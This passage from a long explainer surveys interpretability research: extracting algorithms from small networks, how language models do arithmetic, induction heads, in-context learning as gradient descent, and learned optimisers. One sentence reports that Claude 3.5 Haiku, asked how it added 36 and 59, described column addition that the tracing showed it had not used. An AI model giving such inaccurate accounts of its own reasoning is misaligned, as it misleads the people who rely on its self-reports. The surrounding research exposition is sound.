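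This is a real simplification, but it comes partly from describing the networks more abstractly. McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that different procedures can follow, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their lists differently. Clock and Pizza can be different procedures that fit the same template. To rebuild a particular network exactly, an engineer would need to know which procedure it used.

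The same group made a stronger claim in a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They analysed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the Clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network. They argue that both networks add the two points as vectors, and that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This casts doubt on the middle step of Nanda and colleagues' account, in which attention helps to do the multiplication. The groups still agree that the network starts by placing the numbers on circles and ends by scoring the answers with cosines.

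A plain network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second layer or an embedding cuts the number to a handful, but they don't know why. They also don't know how many units each frequency needs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks use a generalised version of the trigonometric method for other operations in the same mathematical family, such as combining two reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues report that other researchers examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on exact cosets. A convincing mathematical account of a small network can therefore be wrong.

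### From weights to Python automatically

Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the whole process with a method they call MIPS. They worked with recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items in a set of numbers called the hidden state.

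MIPS first looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form, since many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Next, it records the hidden states while the network runs and checks whether they fall into tight clusters. If they do, it labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers and makes a table of which state follows which. Finally, it searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

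The clearest result comes from a network that adds binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits (the current digit of the answer and the carry). In the program that MIPS produced, the new carry is 1 whenever at least two of the old carry and the two input digits are 1. This is the method children learn for adding in columns, and the network found it from examples alone. The researchers then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not have established.

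MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in early 2024, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. This comparison is now out of date. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7. It could keep a running total modulo 3, but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

The networks had learned all of these tasks perfectly, and a person who understands binary addition can easily extend it to base 3, so the failures don't show that the networks lacked a short algorithm. The researchers attribute the failures to the method. Sometimes noise puts a few wrong entries in the table, and then no simple formula fits it. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stores a continuous quantity that doesn't separate into clusters.

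Two groups extended this work to transformers in 2026. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues designed a transformer that is easy to translate into code. It keeps its intermediate results as separate numbers, its attention can only copy a single value from one place to another, and each of its small calculating units normally takes two inputs. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, nearly all of which MIPS had also solved. They also handled five tasks that MIPS can't attempt, which involve continuous quantities such as the motion of an oscillating spring as it gradually comes to rest. The restrictions make the network less capable, and it may need more layers as its inputs get longer.

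In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers of an ordinary design into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer. Their method rewrites the network as a very large RASP program, removes every part that makes little difference to the output and replaces what remains with standard operations where it can. They accept a program if it agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The method often produced short, readable programs for tasks such as copying a sequence or checking that brackets match.

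The method often worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, and failed on those that couldn't. This suggests that some networks learn a short general procedure, while others learn something more entangled that works only on familiar lengths. The method may also be better suited to networks that generalise, because one of its simplifying assumptions tends to hold for them.

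Language models can now do some of this work too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI agents translated a small network that plays the video game Breakout into Python by studying its weights, without being able to run the network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote a program that matched the network in every game state. But another language model had written the network's weights directly, setting only 4 per cent of them, whereas ordinary training on the same game sets nearly all of them. Recovering a program that was deliberately written into the weights is much easier than finding out whether a trained network contains one.

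### What the extraction saved

The algorithm for adding modulo 113 is much shorter than the network's weights. At 16 bits each, the 226,000 weights take 3.6 million bits. A Python program for the trigonometric method fits in 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, making it 1,500 times shorter than the weights. Even if pruning removed 99 per cent of the weights, the program would still be 15 times shorter than the remaining ones.

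However, this network does only one task, and it can't even add modulo 114 without new training, though similar circles turn up in large language models. It also stores almost no knowledge beyond the positions of 113 numbers on five circles, which a formula can generate. Its method can be separated from its facts only because it has so few facts, so the example isn't evidence for or against the commenter's claim that knowledge and procedure are entangled in a language model.

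Understanding what the network does makes it possible to compute the same sums with about 240 times fewer multiplications. The network uses about 275,000 multiplications per sum, by a rough count from its dimensions. The trigonometric method uses 1,150 if the sines and cosines are already in a table, with 20 for the identities and 1,130 to score the 113 answers on five circles.

But nobody would use that program, because it takes hundreds of times more computation than adding the numbers and taking the remainder. The extraction explained the network without improving on existing code, and the same is true of the binary adder that MIPS recovered. In both cases, the researchers chose tasks they already knew how to program. That is sensible when testing an extraction method, but these results can't show how much computation extraction would save on a task that nobody can program.

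Such a task would probably also be harder to analyse. Nanda and colleagues could test their explanation against exact identities because addition corresponds to rotation round a circle. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some operations in modular arithmetic have no known analytical algorithm of this kind. For those operations, the paper measures how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights. This measure can track the network's progress towards a general solution, but it does not give a program that could replace the network.

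## How large language models do arithmetic

The network that adds modulo 113 learned only that task, whereas a large language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text and uses the same weights for everything else it learns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that such models get their answers from thousands of units that each follow one or more simple rules. They found no general procedure like column addition and no memorised table of sums. They called the collection of units a "bag of heuristics", and it is close to what the LessWrong commenter expects to find throughout a network.

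The study tested Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". The answer was always a single token, so the model had to produce it in one pass through its layers, without writing out any steps. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 84 per cent of multiplications and 92 per cent of divisions. The two older models got at most 30 per cent of additions and 9 per cent of subtractions right, so the Llama models are better for studying how a network does arithmetic well.

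### Finding the parts that matter

As in the modular-addition network, each layer has attention, here divided into many separate heads, followed by a block of units, usually called neurons. To find out which parts matter for arithmetic, the researchers used activation patching, which swaps activity between two runs of the model, like the earlier test for carrying:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and record the activity of every part.
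2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the activity of one part with the recording.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

Suppose the swap cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers divide the drop by the new probability of 158 (0.3/0.6 = 0.5) and the rise by the old probability of 38 (0.02/0.01 = 2). The part's score is the average, 1.25. The score is about zero for a part that plays no role in the calculation.

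Very few attention heads scored highly. In Llama3-8B, one head copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the operation and a third copies the second number. Neurons in the second half of the model then compute the answer there. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's activity succeeded reliably only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

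They then checked whether the high-scoring parts, which they call a circuit, are enough by themselves. They replaced the activity of every other part with its average over all arithmetic prompts, and divided the score of the right answer by the highest score of any answer. This ratio is 1 whenever the right answer scores highest. They rescaled the ratio to get *faithfulness*, which is 0 when every part is averaged and 1 when the model is intact. If the ratio is 0.5 with every part averaged and 0.95 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

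The circuit in Llama3-8B reached a high average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations. This doesn't mean that it gets 96 per cent of problems right. In the example with a faithfulness of 0.9, a wrong answer has the highest score.

Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit further. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons for each operation. Judging by the overlap Nikankin and colleagues report, any two operations share about 2,200 of them.

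### How the rules produce 158

In the first layer, one neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another responds to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. After the attention heads copy this information to the equals sign, a neuron in layer 24 responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as 226 being even, and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting particular answers. A neuron that promotes 0 when the two numbers are equal should have no effect here.

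A few rough rules can together identify 158, though no single one does. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 whole numbers. If other neurons raise the scores of even answers and of answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three rules, and a rule for a slightly different range could separate 158 from the other two. The model adds up the scores, so a neuron that fails to respond lowers the right answer's score but doesn't rule it out.

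The researchers looked at what neurons respond to and defined several types of rule, mainly about ranges, remainders and patterns of digits. To label neurons automatically, they compared the sums each rule covers with the same number of sums that a neuron responds to most strongly. They gave a neuron the rule's label if the two sets overlapped by at least 60 per cent. By this test, 91 per cent of the top neurons follow at least one rule. The test is demanding for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. For example, half of all sums have an even first number, so a neuron that responded at random would still overlap with that rule by about 50 per cent.

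Ablation gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label, accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and usually fell less on other sums. They also predicted which neurons should matter for individual sums, using only the two numbers and the answer. Switching those neurons off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number with irrelevant labels. So the labels predict which sums a neuron helps with, even if some describe its behaviour only roughly.

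Llama3-8B's mistakes were harder to explain. The sums it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected too few rules to cover its mistakes. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker when the model was wrong, either because some failed to respond or because they did little to promote that answer.

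The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the rules built up gradually from the earliest stage they examined. They saw no sign that the rules replaced an earlier method, or of a late switch to a general method, as happened in the modular-addition network. But Pythia-6.9B still got most additions in this range wrong at the end of training, so a model that learns to add reliably might develop differently.

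### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a very different conclusion. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B (an updated version of Llama3-8B) add with a version of the Clock algorithm, which rotates points round circles. They used sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and a more helpful prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right.

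In their account, a model stores each number as a position on a line and on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Numbers that differ by a multiple of 10, such as 6, 36 and 96, share a point on the circle with period 10. The circle with period 2 shows only whether a number is odd or even. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and the researchers call the whole arrangement a generalized helix. Describing a number *a* this way takes nine values: its position on the line, plus cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for each period T.

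To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers reconstructed a number's activity from those nine values alone and patched it into the model. At the best layer, the reconstruction had 86 per cent of the effect of patching in the real activity, compared with 73 per cent for a standard statistical summary with nine values and 37 per cent for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

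In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out exactly how the middle layers combine the two helices. This is a serious gap, because understanding that step would show whether the model really uses the Clock algorithm, and the corresponding step in the small modular-addition network is also disputed. The evidence for a helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which the researchers suspect also uses other methods.

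The circles help explain GPT-J's mistakes. If all four counted equally, 95, the right answer to 36 + 59, would score 4. The numbers 85 and 105 would each score 3.81, because they share 95's point on three of the circles and are close to it on the fourth. The number 94 would score only 1.12. More than 70 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten. Failing to carry doesn't seem to explain these errors, because answers that were ten too low were no more common when the sum required a carry.

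### An approximate path and a last-digit path

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network, designed to be easier to interpret, to imitate the model's layers. They then checked their findings by changing activity in the original model.

To add 36 and 59, the model does two calculations at once. One path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and gets roughly 92. The other combines the final 6 with the final 9 and gets a last digit of 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. When the researchers suppressed the part that represents the final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91, so this account isn't exact.

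When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. That is the method in its training text, but the tracing showed no sign that the model had used it.

The last-digit path relies on something like a table of single-digit sums, and mathematically, a network of this kind can't do without an intermediate step. A unit adds up its inputs and responds only if the total is above zero. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair contains the same four inputs. If the unit responds to both of the sums that make 5, it must therefore also respond to at least one that doesn't. Responding to every sum that makes 5 and nothing else takes more than one stage, and units that respond to particular combinations can provide the first. So part of what looks like a collection of special cases may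 come from how networks are built rather than from the lack of a general rule.

These parts also work outside arithmetic exercises. The one for 6 plus 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs, and academic references. In references, the model predicts the year of publication by adding the journal's volume number to the year before the journal began. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, this gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 plus 9 with the part for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

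### Weekdays, months and base 10

A reader offered the commenter the circle of weekdays as an example of clean structure. The example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which found circles of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both models can answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. But GPT-2 has such circles too and can't answer these questions, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

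In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does weekday and month arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers, not by rotating a circular representation of the weekdays or months. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The sum appears around layer 18, but the researchers could not detect a circle of months at the same position in the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

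The best evidence comes from swapping activity between different kinds of question. When the researchers patched the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14. It also gave different numbers for questions whose answers were the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March. A position on the circle of months could not distinguish those two numbers. When the researchers patched the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February.

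The calculation in layer 18 depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. The model uses almost the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. In the period-2 group, for example, one neuron responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd number, and another responds when two even numbers add up to an even number. Without these two neurons, the model shifts some probability to neighbouring numbers that are odd when the correct sum is even, or even when it is odd.

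The experiments cover only one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. To change an answer by moving the sum around its circles, they had to make the change ten times as strong as the model's normal activity. They take this as a hint that later layers also use other information.

### Whether many rules make one algorithm

The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B largely reconcile the two accounts of addition. Nikankin and colleagues describe individual neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe what groups of neurons compute. For example, a neuron that responds to even sums is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, because its response alone doesn't distinguish 14 from 16, but it also helps place the sum on the circle with period 2. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last-digit path does roughly what a circle with period 10 does, and the approximate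 path resembles the line and the larger circles.

But the accounts don't match completely. Some of the parts that matter in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that start with particular digits, and waves with a few fixed periods describe this pattern badly. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of a more varied mechanism. Their study also covers multiplication and division, where the evidence for the helix is weaker.

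Periodic patterns alone can't settle the matter either, because models can share them and still use numbers differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the patterns appear in the number representations of every kind of language model it examined. But a simple classifier can use them to sort numbers by their remainders in only some of the models, depending on the training data, the architecture, how the model splits text into tokens and the training method.

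A set of rules should count as one algorithm if a short description covers the rules and predicts what they will do together. For the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the description would be that the model finds the sum's position on circles with six different periods and chooses the number that best fits those positions. In the experiments on months, when the researchers patched "six months after August" into an addition, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The description explains this error because all six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 share the same point on every circle.

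By this standard, addition in Llama-3.1-8B is mostly one algorithm, plus some machinery that nobody has described as briefly. For multiplication and division, a bag of heuristics is still the best available description. Someone may find a shorter description, as happened with addition, so these results only weakly support the commenter's view that no such description exists.

Even for addition, the algorithm is less general than the column addition children learn, which works on numbers of any length. These experiments used numbers short enough to fit in a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might use another method. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Separate circuits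 would be closer to column addition, but they don't show that a model can add numbers of any length.

### What replacing the sum would save

A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations for each token. A processor can add two whole numbers of up to 19 digits with a single instruction, and it always gets the right answer. For someone who uses a language model only to add, replacing it with ordinary code would reduce the number of operations by a factor of roughly 16 billion, far more than the thousandfold reduction that the commenter says is impossible.

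Addition is precisely defined, so the replacement can save computation by ignoring how the model adds. Running only the relevant parts of the model would save much less. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has about 12,000 weights, so the 3,200 neurons used for one arithmetic operation need about 79 million multiplications and additions, not counting the attention heads and earlier layers that supply their input.

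The saving almost disappears in a model that also has to do other tasks. Those 79 million operations are half a per cent of the total for a token, and the 28 neurons in layer 18 account for about 0.004 per cent. Engineers who replaced them with a perfect adder would still have to run nearly all of the model, even though arithmetic seems fairly separate from its other abilities. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the arithmetic neurons ruined arithmetic but left many other skills comparatively intact.

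Developers already get most of the benefit, without having to understand the model's weights, by giving the model a calculator. The model writes out the sum or a short program, a processor runs it, and the result goes back into the text. This makes a single sum more reliable but doesn't reduce the computation, because each token of the request still takes 16 billion operations. It does reduce the computation when one request covers many sums. If the model added a million pairs of numbers itself, at one token per answer, it would need at least 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Writing a 50-token program to do the same job takes 8 × 10¹¹, or 20,000 times fewer, and running the million additions adds a negligible number.

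A calculator can't help with the rest of the problem, such as recognising that a reference to volume 36 of a journal calls for a sum. Feucht and colleagues found the same limit in questions about months. Llama-3.1-8B gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October" because it correctly adds 10 and 20 but fails to convert 30 to June. Patching showed that the model had worked out the correct sum in 63 per cent of the questions like this that it got wrong.

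## Networks that contain or act as learning algorithms

A routine that learns could serve almost any task with a pattern in it, so it is a better candidate for a general algorithm than a routine that can only add. Language models do seem to learn while they run, which researchers call in-context learning. If someone types a list of English words paired with words from an invented language, then repeats one of the English words, the model will usually supply its partner, even though the pairs never appeared in its training text and its weights have not changed. Engineers have also trained networks whose only function is to train other networks. In both cases, gradient descent has produced a learning algorithm.

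### Induction heads

Some in-context learning is just copying. If a story mentions Elena Vasquez and later says "Elena" again, "Vasquez" is a good guess for the next token. Two attention heads in different layers can make that guess together:

1. At every token, a head in an earlier layer copies information about the token before it. "Vasquez" now carries a record that it followed "Elena".
2. When the model reaches the second "Elena", a head in a later layer looks for tokens that followed "Elena", finds "Vasquez" and raises its score.

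The head in the later layer is called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified such heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to output it. Statistics memorised from the training text can't help predict random tokens, so the head must be following a rule.

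They also argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap widened abruptly early in training, just as the induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gap widened at that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

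Later experiments confirmed that induction heads matter for artificial sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their predictions to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. Induction heads also have a simple origin, at least in a stripped-down transformer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training such a model on a minimal task can change its weights in only 19 independent directions, and finds that three of them account for the appearance of an induction head.

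### Learning a task or recognising it

People usually use in-context learning for more than copying. They give a model a few examples of a task, such as turning words into their opposites, and expect it to do the same with a new word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that this ability depends mainly on other attention heads, which produce a function vector, a pattern of activity that represents the task. Adding this vector to a model's activity can make the model do the task without any examples.

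To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task properly. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer. They compared the highest-scoring heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models with over a billion weights, switching off induction heads hurt performance about as little as switching off random heads, as long as the researchers left the top function-vector heads on. Switching off function-vector heads hurt performance much more, even when they left the top induction heads on.

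This contradicts the earlier measurements less than it seems to. In most of these models, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads for the gap between early and late tokens, which is what Olsson and colleagues had measured. Many function-vector heads also started out as induction heads and changed during training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an intermediate kind of head that performs induction on abstract symbols and whose outputs resemble function vectors.

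A function vector may be more like an index to skills the model already has than like a learning algorithm. A model that has seen thousands of pairs of opposites in training needs the examples in its prompt only to identify which skill to use. As evidence for this view, *Learning without training* (2025) cites the finding that giving the examples random labels often does little harm to performance. The commenter could accept all of this, because identifying a skill helps only if the model already has it. But recognizing an existing skill can't explain how a model learns invented words, so models must also do some learning in context.

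### One step of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed a more powerful mechanism in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They showed that an attention layer can do gradient descent on a small model that exists only in the network's activity.

Suppose a prompt contains N pairs of numbers, x and y, in which y is always the same multiple of x, and then a new x whose y the network has to predict. The small model is y = wx, with a single weight w. Its average error on the examples is

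L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weight by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

If w starts at 0, the new weight is (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Attention does a very similar calculation. It multiplies a *query* from the current token by a *key* from each earlier token to see how well they match, then adds up the earlier tokens' *values* in proportion to those matches. Before adding them up, ordinary attention uses the softmax function to rescale the matches so they sum to 1. Linear attention leaves out this step, so its output is Σ valueᵢ(keyᵢ × query). If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is the new x, multiplying the output by η/N gives exactly the prediction above.

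For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, the sum of the products is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and η/N is 0.2, so the weight goes from 0 to 2. The answer for an input of 3 is therefore 6. The attention layer computes the same answer without working out the weight. It multiplies the query, 3, by the keys, 1 and 2, to get 3 and 6. It then multiplies these by the values, 2 and 4, to get 6 and 24, and multiplies their sum, 30, by 0.2 to get 6.

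The step size has to suit the data. With the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6), the right weight is still 2, but the same step size gives a weight of 0.2 × (8 + 18) = 5.2, so the answer for 3 is 15.6 instead of 6. A layer whose weights fix the step size therefore learns well only from inputs about as large as those it trained on.

### What trained layers do

The derivation shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts of ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output. The rule connecting inputs to outputs differed in every prompt, so the layer couldn't memorise it.

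The trained layer's predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched those the researchers had derived by hand, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed just as well. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent had equally large errors. This is strong evidence that the layer performs gradient descent, because the match covers weights as well as predictions and extends to inputs outside the training range. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved the claim in its title for a single layer of this kind.

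Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which helps when the error is much steeper in some directions than in others. For a five-layer network, they had to tune ten numbers to get a close match.

They also tried prompts closer to ordinary text, with each x and its y as separate tokens. The network had to bring each pair together before the gradient step could work, and its first layer learned to do this by copying from neighbouring tokens. The induction circuit begins in much the same way. The copying needed softmax, but a single softmax head was worse than linear attention at the gradient step. Two heads did much better, because most of the distortion from softmax cancels when the layer subtracts one head's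 output from the other's.

### Newton's method

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that deeper transformers use a faster method than gradient descent. Least squares, the standard exact method for such problems, divides the average of xy by the average of x², which corrects for the size of the inputs. For the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6), this gives 13/6.5 = 2. A network has no division operation, but Newton's method can find 1/6.5 by multiplying and subtracting. It repeatedly replaces a guess m with m(2 − 6.5m). If the first guess is 0.1, the error shrinks from 35 per cent to 12, then 1.5, then 0.02.

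Newton's method squares the error at every iteration, while gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 only multiplies it by 0.35. Reducing the error from 35 per cent to 0.02 per cent therefore takes three iterations of Newton's method or seven steps of gradient descent. The next three iterations of Newton's method reduce the error as much as another 56 gradient steps. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer of their transformers made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The transformers also handled data in which some inputs vary far more than others, which gradient descent handles poorly.

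The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest, because the transformation that von Oswald and colleagues had to add for deeper networks also corrects for differences in steepness, which is why Newton's method is fast. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews this work and cites further experiments in which transformers' answers closely matched those of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights. Many methods give nearly the same answer when the data are clean, so telling them apart requires unusual data or examining the network's layers.

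### Several strategies in one network

A network can change how it learns from context during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two strategies for using examples. For example, a network might train on balls drawn from two urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and the other with 20 per cent, and then see red, red, blue. A memorising strategy uses only the two urns from training. The first urn is four times as likely as the second to be the source of these balls, so the chance of another red ball is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A generalising strategy allows for any mixture of colours. It adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the observed count, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

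Transformers trained on urns, regression problems or classification behaved like a weighted average of the two strategies. Using three adjustable numbers, the researchers could predict the weighting almost perfectly from how well each strategy fitted the data and how complex it was, without looking inside the network. This partly supports the idea that training prefers short programs. At intermediate numbers of training tasks, however, the network first used the general strategy, then abandoned it for the memorising one, which made better predictions on the tasks it kept seeing. The network that learned to add modulo 113 memorised first and generalised later.

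In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which the chance of each next state depended only on the current one, then looked inside the networks to find the procedures they used. A network could count single states or pairs of neighbouring states, and could use those counts either to predict directly or to work out which of its training processes had produced the sequence. They found a separate circuit for each of the four combinations. The circuit that predicted directly from pair counts was a form of induction head, which looked up every earlier occurrence of the current state and averaged what had followed.

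The memorising circuit for pairs first identified which process had produced the sequence, then used the result to change how later layers responded. This required storing the probabilities for every training process. Networks trained on few processes learned to do this, but those trained on enough processes kept using the general method indefinitely, probably because they couldn't store and retrieve so many sets of probabilities. So the same architecture can learn either a short learning rule or many sets of probabilities and a way to look them up, depending on how varied its training data are.

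### Do language models do this?

Ordinary language models train on text, not on endless regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that results from the toy networks are therefore weak evidence about language models. The weights that von Oswald and colleagues derived would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, has a far smaller share of zeros.

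They also compared giving the model examples in its prompt with training it on the same examples. The order of the examples makes no difference to the gradient step above, since 2 + 8 equals 8 + 2, but changing their order in the prompt made a large difference to the model's output. The two methods also favoured different tokens. After training on eight examples, the model categorised 42 per cent of news articles correctly. It needed training on 512 examples to reach 69 per cent, roughly what it could do with a few examples in its prompt.

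This rules out the claim that in-context learning is the same as training the whole model on the prompt. It is weaker evidence against the claim that in-context learning is a gradient step on a smaller model inside the network, because nobody knows where in LLaMA-7B such a model would be. Shen and colleagues tried two likely places but could not search every possible one. An approximate gradient step, mixed with other mechanisms that depend on the order of the examples, could also have produced their results.

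*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites newer evidence from toy networks in its survey of the dispute. Hill and colleagues found that transformers trained to do regression in context failed when the inputs came from a different distribution. The paper treats this failure as a sign of memorisation. The failure is evidence that the transformers weren't using least squares, which would still have worked. But they could have been taking a gradient step with a fixed step size, which fails in the same way, as the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 6) show.

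Theorists continue to extend the gradient-descent account. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for example, applies it to ordinary attention and to classification. But its practical reach now looks modest. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, including von Oswald, 2026) describes gradient-like learning as a finding from "restricted regression settings". The team tested induction heads and function-vector heads in their own language models, with up to 3 billion weights, and found that both contribute to in-context learning. Nobody has shown that a language model trained on ordinary text relies on gradient descent to learn from its prompt.

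### Networks trained to be optimisers

Engineers can train a network to act as a learning algorithm. In ordinary training, a short formula called an optimiser uses each gradient to change a weight. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a network. Developers use this network to train many others, and they adjust its weights so that the others learn faster. This is called meta-learning.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, examined optimisers trained on four different tasks to find out why they beat well-tuned, hand-designed optimisers. Most of the mechanisms they found were already known, though the researchers describe some as new. The optimisers had learned momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. If 90 per cent carries over, a steady gradient eventually produces steps ten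 times as large. They had also learned gradient clipping, which limits the effect of unusually large gradients, and ways to vary the step size during training and adapt it to the problem.

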